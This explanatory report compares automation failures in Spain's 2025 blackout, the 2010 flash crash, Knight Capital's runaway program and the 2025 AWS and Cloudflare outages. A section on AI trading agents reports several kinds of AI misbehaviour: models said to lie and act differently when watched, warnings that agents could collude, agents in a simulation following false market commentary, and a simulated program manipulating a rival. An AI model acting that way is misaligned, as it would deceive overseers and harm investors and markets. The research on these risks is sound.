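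Unlike the manual reactors, the protection relays acted automatically, and some were set to trip below the legal voltage limits or without a delay to let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only about 418 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage on the plants' side was too high because the tap changer had not yet adjusted to the rapid rise. If so, the relay protected local equipment from a real overvoltage but harmed the grid as a whole. A person could not have reviewed the trip in time, so the remedy is to check the settings beforehand, as the panel recommends.

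Spain's voltage limits left little room for these errors. Its 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe stops at 420 kV. The rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The gap between the highest permitted operating voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect was therefore at most 5 kV. A 420 kV limit would have widened it to 15 or 20 kV and given operators and automatic controls more time to respond.

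The panel did not rank these causes, but several would have mattered even if the reactors had switched automatically. The manual step did most of its harm because the faster layer of control above it was weak.

### Red Eléctrica's account

Red Eléctrica blames the power plants for the blackout. Its *The SO presents its report* (2025) maintains that the company's reactors worked correctly and that such equipment cannot replace the continuous control that generators were required to provide. The company had planned the day assuming that every plant would follow the rules. Grid operators normally prepare for the failure of any single component, and Red Eléctrica counted twelve failures on 28 April. Many of the trips were not independent, because each one raised the voltage and made the next more likely, so the blackout was less of a coincidence than that count suggests.

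Red Eléctrica declared in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) that it "did not fail" and that official reports had confirmed its conclusions point by point. It has strong evidence on one issue, because panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the blackout did not happen if the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. But the company's summary of the causes leaves out the manual reactors and Spain's wide voltage range, both of which the panel included.

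Other official bodies have been more critical. The Spanish government's inquiry held Red Eléctrica largely responsible because it failed to schedule the right mix of power stations, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the big power companies, and Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known. The panel had no mandate to assign liability. It included one expert from Red Eléctrica, but experts from two unaffected grid operators led it.

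Spain has since changed the rule on renewable plants. By April 2026, plants with a combined capacity of 12.5 GW were providing the new voltage-control service, including 4.5 GW from renewables, cogeneration and waste.

### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

Load shedding is a grid's automatic last defence against a shortage of generation. When the frequency falls to set thresholds, relays disconnect some consumption so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. In Spain, the relays first disconnected pumps that move water uphill to store energy, about 2,000 MW of them at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. At 49 Hz they began to cut off industrial customers and parts of the local networks.

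The panel found that the system worked as designed. By the time it started, however, the frequency was falling because high voltage was disconnecting generators, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further. The voltage rose because many customers' machines contain coils that absorb reactive power, and because the lines that had supplied them now carried less current. Disconnecting customers should have closed the gap between generation and consumption, but it also made more generators likely to trip, which widened the gap again.

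Load shedding did not cause the blackout. Bialek reports that, according to the later investigation, neither blocking it nor adding inertia (the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency) would have saved the grid. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe because too many generators were disconnecting too quickly.

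The panel wants defence plans to respond to fast changes in voltage before the frequency starts to fall. It also wants load-shedding relays to check which way power is flowing before they disconnect a district, because disconnecting one with a lot of solar power can remove more generation than consumption and make a shortage worse. The effect of an automatic pause in a stock market likewise depends on which quantity triggers it and on what traders do when it begins.

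## Stock-market crashes and automatic trading pauses

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. A program that sold futures contracts faster as trading grew contributed to the fall, and a five-second automatic pause came just before the recovery. Events moved too fast for people to understand them. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. They had more time than people had in the flash crash, but they could not tell where the trades were coming from and had no rule for when to switch the program off.

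### A sale that sped up as trading grew

The contracts were E-Minis, which traders use to bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A big investor decided to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the sale. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their final findings, released that September.

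At 14:32 the investor started a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 40,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 3,600. This rule works when heavy trading means that many people want to buy, which was not the case on 6 May. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. They soon resold the contracts, and each resale added to the volume that set the program's pace. CNN Money (2010) reported that the program responded to the rise in volume by sending more sell orders.

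A simple model shows how strong this feedback can become. Suppose that other trading amounts to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times in that minute, including the first sale. The volume in minute n is then

V(n) = B + 0.09m × V(n − 1)

If 0.09m is less than 1, where m is the number of trades per contract, the volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09m). That is 10% above B with one trade per contract, 82% above B with five, and ten times B with ten. With twelve, the volume keeps growing. Real traders reach their position limits long before it could grow indefinitely, but the same 9% setting can be harmless in a calm market and dangerous when contracts change hands quickly. The setting capped the program's share of trading but, unlike a rate limit in a cloud system, did not cap the number of contracts per minute.

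By 14:45 fast traders were trading the contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading in that time, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program counted these trades as volume, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

The same investor had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, a rate of at most 250 a minute. On 6 May the whole sale took around 20 minutes, or about 3,750 contracts a minute. The slower sale gave people many chances to see how the market was reacting and to hold back. However, market conditions differed between the two days, and a fully automatic program that tracked the price would also have slowed down.

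### Five seconds without trading

At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. It does this when the next trades would push the price beyond a set range. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, even though the investor's program kept selling for several more minutes.

The five-second pause interrupted the rapid reselling and gave buyers' orders time to arrive, but it was too short for people to investigate the fall and decide whether to intervene. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one event is not enough to establish this. Prices had already fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes, so bargain hunters might have come anyway.

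Individual shares had no such pause, and some of the worst trades came after E-Minis had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could check for errors. Stopping made sense for each firm, but together these stops removed buyers from a market that stayed open. Orders to sell "at the market price" were then filled at whatever bids remained, and some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from recent levels.

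### Disputes about the cause

The staff report made the investor's program famous, but some commentators thought the program was too simple an explanation for the crash. A columnist in WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* was disappointed that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. But the staff also described other causes, including a market already under stress from the European debt crisis.

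CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the investor's sales made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and that more than half of them came while prices were rising. The timing is consistent with the staff's finding that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45. The 1.3% figure is a weaker objection because resales inflated the volume. It is better to compare the program's sales with the imbalance between longer-term sellers and buyers during the fall, which the staff put at no less than 30,000 contracts. The program's 35,000 were enough to account for an imbalance of about that size.

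A second dispute is over the fast traders' role in the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) found that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so a sudden change in their behaviour is unlikely to have started the crash. But they bought only to resell soon after, so they could not absorb a large sale, and their reselling added to the trading volume that the program used to set its rate of selling.

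In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, which made supply look larger than it was. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. But Sarao had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash, so they were at most one of several causes. These explanations are compatible, since false orders and general anxiety could both have left fewer buyers for the program.

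### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a routine update made SMARS send orders repeatedly.

SMARS still contained code for a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its activation flag. The technician who copied the new code to the servers missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required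 anyone to.

When trading began on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete, but the information did not reach SMARS. Without this feedback to end each order, the server kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

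From 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses either by including the messages in its monitoring or by having a second technician check the update.

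After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the position exceeded it. On average that morning, Knight was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and under heavy trading its figures were late and wrong. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly identify the program responsible.

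The technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no guidance on when to do so. Staff may also have hesitated because SMARS carried at least 1% of all US share trading, so disconnecting it would have interrupted legitimate orders.

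One of Knight's trading groups already used software that automatically shut down certain strategies when losses passed a limit. Linking SMARS to a firm-wide limit in a similar way could have stopped the orders early, without waiting for staff to diagnose the fault. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

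A pause triggered by share prices would have been a poor substitute for a limit inside Knight. The firm's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, and 37 of those moved by more than 10%. In many of the others, Knight could accumulate unwanted shares without causing an alarming price move.

### How pauses and price bands work now

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell by about 9% at its lowest point on 6 May, so trading continued. Later that month the chair of the SEC told lawmakers that the regulator and the exchanges were preparing pauses for individual stocks. Exchanges introduced the pauses in June and began to replace them with price bands in 2013.

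| US rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one stock | A price 5% from the average of the past five minutes, for most large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if quotes stay at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, first two levels | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt, unless it is after 15:25 |
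| Market-wide circuit breaker, third level | The S&P 500 falls 20% | The market closes for the day |

If a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes, they can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. The band moves with the average, so it allows a gradual fall but prevents a sudden drop to one cent. When the price reaches the edge of the band, a 15-second wait allows new orders to bring it back without a halt. Smaller companies and low-priced shares have wider bands.

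After a pause, the stock's main exchange restarts trading with an auction. It collects orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose someone wants to sell 1,000 shares at any price. In ordinary trading, if the only bids at that moment are for 200 shares at $50 and for the rest at one cent, 800 shares sell for a cent each. During a five-minute pause, other buyers might add bids for 300 shares at $49 and 600 at $48. The auction can then sell all 1,000 shares at $48.

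A five-minute pause also gives people time to look for an error or move money, which the five-second pause did not. The pause slows trading only after sharp price moves, while an approval step would slow it every day.

The market-wide circuit breaker halted US trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group's own members operate the system it was judging, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts. Prices kept falling after some of the halts, as they should if the news is bad, because a halt can give buyers time to appear but doesn't change what shares are worth.

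### The case against pauses

Investors who see the market nearing the threshold for a halt may sell early, for fear of being unable to sell later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam's theoretical paper *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed how trading early for this reason can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

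China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares reached the first threshold within a quarter of an hour of the market opening, and the second within a minute or two of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule that week. Bad economic news might have pushed prices down anyway, but the small gap between the thresholds gave investors a strong reason to sell before the market closed. The gap is wider in the US, where the thresholds are 7% and 13%.

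On 24 August 2015, separate trading halts in many US securities caused problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Most of these products were funds whose shares represent a basket of stocks. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many stocks opened late or were paused, so traders could not value the baskets reliably or hedge their purchases. Some traders withdrew, and the funds' prices fell much further than those of the stocks they held.

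The bands themselves added to the problem. If a fund opened at an unreasonably low price, its band was set around that price and could then block the recovery. Exchanges have since changed how they set the first band of the day. They also made other trading venues wait for the main exchange's auction, and extended the pause if buyers and sellers were still too far apart. These changes address the reopening, but a halt in one security still removes information that people need to price another.

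### The Bank of England's warnings about AI traders

Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who or what is trading. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether AI agents that can devise and carry out trading strategies will need further safeguards (Breeden, 2026). Breeden was concerned that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way and amplify a market fall. Possible safeguards included measures such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a question for research, not yet a proposed rule.

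Breeden considered a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic". However, the Hong Kong outlet now財經 reported in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie and behave differently when someone is watching, and insisted that a human must answer for the model. A firm could meet that demand by having an accountable manager set limits in advance, even if nobody reviews individual trades.

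The Bank of England's tone on AI has changed as the technology has developed. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank rejected lawmakers' criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that it was working on tests of herding. By November Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Hall's first statement was about current risks and his second was about what agents could do, so the two do not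 conflict.

In its assessment that month, the committee still found limited use of such agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee warned that even if every agent worked as intended, agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond. In an October survey by the Bank and another UK regulator, 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

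Those figures cover all kinds of financial work. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported from the same survey that autonomous use in trading remained limited. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an interest in that forecast, but it is consistent with the survey.

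### What simulated markets show

With so few agents trading on their own, researchers have mostly studied them in artificial markets. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separated two parts of a trader's behaviour. One part pushes the price towards the asset's true value. The other is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. If traders make independent errors in this second part, the errors cancel out in a large group. If the errors are correlated, some of their effect remains however many traders there are:

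variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's error, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' errors. The team asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 situations and obtained a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor, ρσ², of 0.010. By the formula, ten traders would reduce the variance to about 0.011 and a hundred to close to 0.010, whereas a hundred independent traders would reduce it to 0.0002.

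More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. If that holds in real markets, using several AI suppliers will give less protection than it seems to. The evidence is modest, though, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from only seven models, so they were not independent observations, and most of the models were small and cheap.

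The team then ran a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. AI agents traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the team varied the agents' share of the market. With accurate information, a larger share of AI agents kept the price closer to the true value. The agents' similarity helped because they agreed on the right correction.

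In another version, every agent received eight false comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When only AI agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. All the agents' orders had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 68% of orders from Google's Gemini did, compared with 54% from Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 42% from the more capable Claude Sonnet.

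The test was severe because the false comments were unanimous, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The result therefore partly measures how readily the models follow instructions hidden in market commentary. Real traders would see conflicting sources and might profit by betting against the crowd. But a false report can spread widely before anyone corrects it. The experiment shows how agents that normally steady a market can destabilise it together.

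Other simulations give mixed evidence on whether AI agents herd. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a more detailed stock market, with dividends and a list of waiting orders, and gave agents different strategies and information. The agents followed their strategies consistently. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways in that market. The survey also describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than human subjects because they relied mostly on their own information. How much agents herd may therefore depend on whether they receive the same information and instructions.

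Agents might also cause harm by exploiting other traders. In one simulation covered by the survey, a trading program learned to influence a rival through posts on an artificial social network and raised its own profit by about 50%. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. No study in the survey had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, so it is unknown how common this would be.

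The Bank of England is working on *Project Logos* (2026) with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. According to a project poster, the researchers also want to study stress and explore interventions. The project was still under way in June, with no published results.

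Any kill switch would also have to work with incomplete information. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model circuit breakers as controllers that can observe only part of the system. A regulator watching prices might be unable to tell whether agents were spreading an error or reacting correctly to bad news. Switching off only the AI agents could remove the traders who were correcting prices, much as firms' private pauses removed buyers in 2010. Halting all trading would avoid that, but agents that shared a false belief would resume the same trades afterwards unless someone had corrected the information during the halt.

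## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, erased the internet address of one of the company's databases and could not restore it. Engineers restored it by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then other automatic systems had begun to fail, and full recovery took until the next afternoon. Unlike Spain's grid operators, who had working equipment but no time to connect it, Amazon's engineers had hours to respond. But hundreds of alarms obscured the cause, and some of the engineers' repair tools relied on the software that had failed.

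The fault arose in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's regional groups of data centres. It disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit. University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites a Reuters report that ranked it as the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. Converge Digest counted more than 75 affected AWS services. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* adds that some internet-connected mattresses became unusable and that UK taxpayers could not reach the tax authority's website.

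### Why Amazon automates its address book

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names that people can read into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect. If it returns no address for a service, programs cannot reach that service, even if all its servers are working.

DynamoDB, the database at the centre of the outage, stores data for AWS customers and for many of Amazon's own services. Its DNS records point to load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among servers. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team described the system in a conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, with hundreds of servers behind each one. The load balancers differ in capacity, so each has a weight. A load balancer with a weight of 2 receives about twice as many requests as one with a weight of 1.

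According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. These records have to change when Amazon adds servers, hardware fails or traffic shifts. If a person took 30 seconds to check each record, checking 200,000 of them would take almost 70 days without a break.

Amazon divided the work between two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, which lists the load balancers and weights for each of DynamoDB's addresses. Three Enactors each copy the plans into Amazon's DNS service. They run in separate groups of data centres, so if one fails, the other two can carry on. Two Enactors can apply the same plan without harm. Dividing the work also limits the effect of some errors. If the Planner breaks, it writes no new plans, but the existing addresses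 keep working.

### How the automation deleted a plan in use

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. It then applied the plan to DynamoDB's addresses one by one. Each address had a lock that only one Enactor could hold at a time, and an Enactor that found the lock taken waited and tried again. The process usually finished quickly enough that the check was still valid at the end.

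On 19 October one Enactor fell far behind. AWS's summary mentions only "unusually high delays", but Howard later explained that this Enactor had failed to obtain a lock several times in a row, although such failures should have been spread evenly among the three Enactors. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing new plans and the other Enactors kept applying them. The table shows the sequence, using plan numbers that Howard made up for the talk.

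| Step | Delayed Enactor | Another Enactor | Plan in use at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, then waits for a lock | Applies plans as usual | An older plan |
| 2 | Still waiting | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Obtains the lock and applies plan 110 | Begins to clean up old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Continues with plan 110 | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |

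Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. The clean-up existed because every plan created a new set of records, and Amazon did not want to run out of them. It kept recent plans and deleted much older ones, on the assumption that no Enactor would still be using a plan that old.

Having a person approve each plan would probably not have prevented the failure. Plans 110 and 145 were both valid when the Planner wrote them, but the Enactors applied them in the wrong order. A better safeguard would have been to repeat the freshness check when making each change, or to prevent the clean-up from deleting a plan in use.

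The Enactors should have repaired the empty record within moments by applying the next plan, but a feature intended to help operators prevented this. Each time an Enactor changed an address, it also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could go back to it. The two changes formed a single transaction, so if one failed, neither took effect. Now there was no plan to point to, and the software could not handle that case, so every new plan failed.

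Lorin Hochstein points out in *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that five features meant to improve reliability combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback pointer. Each protected against a failure that someone had foreseen. A more careful review of the original design would not have found the fault, because later changes to the software had introduced the race condition. After the outage, Amazon's engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct.

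### What slowed the engineers

The table gives the main events in Pacific time, which AWS uses in its summary.

| Time | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's main address becomes empty | 0 |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers locate the cause in DynamoDB's DNS records | 50 minutes |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes restore important internal tools | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | 2 hours 37 minutes |
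| 5:28 AM | The server-management system recovers | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| 1:50 PM | New virtual servers start normally again, without restrictions | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on | 14 hours 21 minutes |

Nobody could have intervened between the delayed Enactor's change and the deletion, because the two happened almost at the same time. After that, people could only shorten the outage. Engineers had the authority to act, but at first they lacked the information and means to do so.

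The DynamoDB team responsible for the DNS software received hundreds of alarms. One of them identified the cause directly, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the others. Howard warned against the common habit of adding another alarm after every failure, because in a large outage each extra alarm makes the important one harder to find. The records also had long, machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names. Tired engineers found these hard to compare in the middle of the night, though software handles them easily.

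Finding the cause took about a third of the time needed to restore the records, and repairing it took the rest. The team had practised for situations in which the system could not apply new plans, but its tools relied on the Enactors themselves working. The engineers could have restored the records without these tools, but they chose to repair some of the tools first because they expected that to be faster overall. So having practised for the wrong failure was a bigger problem here than the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge.

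Amazon had tried to avoid this kind of dependency. Other AWS teams with a similar design store their locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team stored its locks in the DNS service because it could not rely on DynamoDB while repairing it. However, the team overlooked the same problem in tools that needed an Enactor to repair an Enactor.

Customers also lost repair tools. Until 1:25 AM, many could not sign in to the website they use to control their AWS services. They could not open support cases until 2:40 AM, even though the support site had moved to another region as planned. That site checks customers' accounts with a separate system and is designed to skip the check if the system fails to respond. During the outage the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

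### The server manager that could not catch up

The outage continued after Amazon restored DynamoDB, because the system that manages Amazon's physical servers depended on DynamoDB. This system holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it must renew every few minutes. It could not renew the leases without DynamoDB, so they expired across the region for more than two and a half hours. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but new ones could not start on a physical server without a lease.

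When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the system tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can continue indefinitely. Suppose 10,000 servers need leases, the system processes 1,000 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. In the first five minutes, the system grants 5,000 leases. The other 5,000 requests then expire, and 5,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the system still processes the expired requests, that takes another five minutes, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it grants no more leases even though it is working at full speed.

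AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers proceeded cautiously for fear of making it worse, and several attempts failed. At 4:14 AM, 109 minutes after DynamoDB returned, they limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system, which emptied the queues. Every server had a lease 74 minutes later. Limiting requests sped up recovery because requests could then finish before they expired. In the example, a limit of 4,000 at a time would let all of them succeed. A tested procedure could have saved much of the 109 minutes before the restarts.

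The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. From 5:28 AM new servers could start again, but many received their network settings late. This delay left them without a working network connection and set off a second loop.

### Health checks that removed working machines

AWS constantly tests its network load balancers and the servers behind them. When a machine fails a test, software removes its address from DNS and restores it when a later test succeeds. This normally protects customers, because a broken machine soon stops receiving requests.

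On the morning of 20 October, the health-check system began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Some tests failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. Because the next test could pass, working machines repeatedly left service and returned. This switching put more load on the health-check system, which delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres that appears faulty. Customers saw connection errors when the remaining machines could not carry the load.

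Automatic failover was meant to protect the system, but it was removing capacity the system needed, as happened when power plants disconnected themselves in Spain. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, but engineers did not switch off automatic failover until 9:36 AM. All healthy machines could then return to service, and the connection errors ended. Automatic failover stayed off for more than four and a half hours. If a group of data centres had really failed in that time, engineers might have had to respond manually.

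Other automatic repairs made matters worse because they were designed as if AWS could always start a replacement. Failed health checks caused software to shut down servers belonging to Lambda, which runs customers' programs, while new servers were hard to obtain. Redshift, which analyses data, began replacing machines whose login credentials had expired, and the replacements got stuck. Operators restored the last affected Redshift systems at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after the DNS fault.

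### Switching off the automation

Engineers also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. They finished at 5:38 AM, according to the times in Kazuya's transcript, three hours after restoring the records in Virginia. By then they knew that a race condition existed but not exactly how it worked, and it could have occurred in any other region at any time.

Turning off the automation worked because DNS could safely keep returning the last set of addresses. While it was off, Amazon could not easily add capacity, but it plans additions weeks or months ahead and could wait. The loss of fast, automated responses to partial failures probably mattered more. Engineers had a tested correction by 22 October, installed it in a first region on 24 October, and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October.

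Switching off the DNS automation would not have helped in Virginia at 11:49 PM, because the record was already empty and someone had to restore it. Switching off failover helped immediately, because the machines were healthy and only the loop was keeping them out of service. A trading pause is limited in the same way as switching off the DNS automation, because it can stop further trades but cannot undo those already made.

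### Limits on how fast automation may act

AWS said in its summary that it would correct the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect DNS plans. It would test how the server manager recovers from a mass loss of leases, and limit new work on the network-settings system based on the length of its queue. It would also cap the capacity that a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

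The last change is a rate limit on failover. Suppose an application runs in three groups of data centres, each at 60% of capacity. If failover removes one group, the other two run at 90%. If it removes a second, the last would have to run at 180%, so many requests would fail. Allowing failover to remove only one group at a time prevents false alarms from causing this overload.

The rule can cause requests to fail when the alarms are correct. If two of the three groups fail and the rule keeps one of them in service, half of all requests go to failed machines. At 60% usage this matters little, because the one working group could not have handled all the traffic anyway. At 30% usage, the working group could have handled all the traffic by running at 90%, so the failures would be unnecessary. A good limit therefore depends on spare capacity. AWS does not say in its summary how large its limit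 is or whether it varies.

Howard raised the possibility of separating urgent DNS changes from routine ones. Most new plans came from added capacity or planned shifts in traffic, and these changes could be spread over hours. Only a few changes, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of data centres, had to happen at once. With fewer plans, the delayed Enactor's plan would not have been old enough for the clean-up to delete it. Slowing routine changes would also leave time to introduce them gradually and have people review them. But Howard noted that engineers know the present system works in an emergency because it runs all the time, whereas a separate emergency route might fail when they needed it.

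Amazon is also dividing DynamoDB into independent units, each with its own DNS management, so that one faulty change cannot affect a whole region. This takes time because customers have to update their software. As of July 2026, AWS's list of reports on major failures included none after the October outage. But the region remains a weak point. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) cites monitoring data that show ten major outages there in 2025, totalling almost 34 hours, nearly three times as long as in the next-worst region. outages.live's *AWS* (2026) recorded new connectivity problems there on 15 November 2026 but gave no cause.

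### Cloudflare's outages

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, whose Traffic Manager reroutes web traffic automatically, had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file that helps its software recognise automated visitors. To keep up with attackers, a program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. A database change filled the file with duplicate entries, pushing it over a size limit and crashing the software that handles traffic. At first only part of the database had the change, so each cycle could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped the automatic updates and inserted an old file by hand, and most traffic soon recovered.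 Amazon's DNS automation had stopped working after its mistake, but Cloudflare's kept distributing bad files, so engineers had to stop it before a repair could last.

Cloudflare's own security systems also kept its engineers from reaching tools they needed, according to *Code Orange* (2025), which the company published after a second, shorter outage on 5 December. Some internal systems had failed along with the network, and only a handful of people could use the emergency access routes. By the spring of 2026, the company had created backup access for 18 important services and tested it in a drill with more than 200 staff (Cloudflare, 2026).

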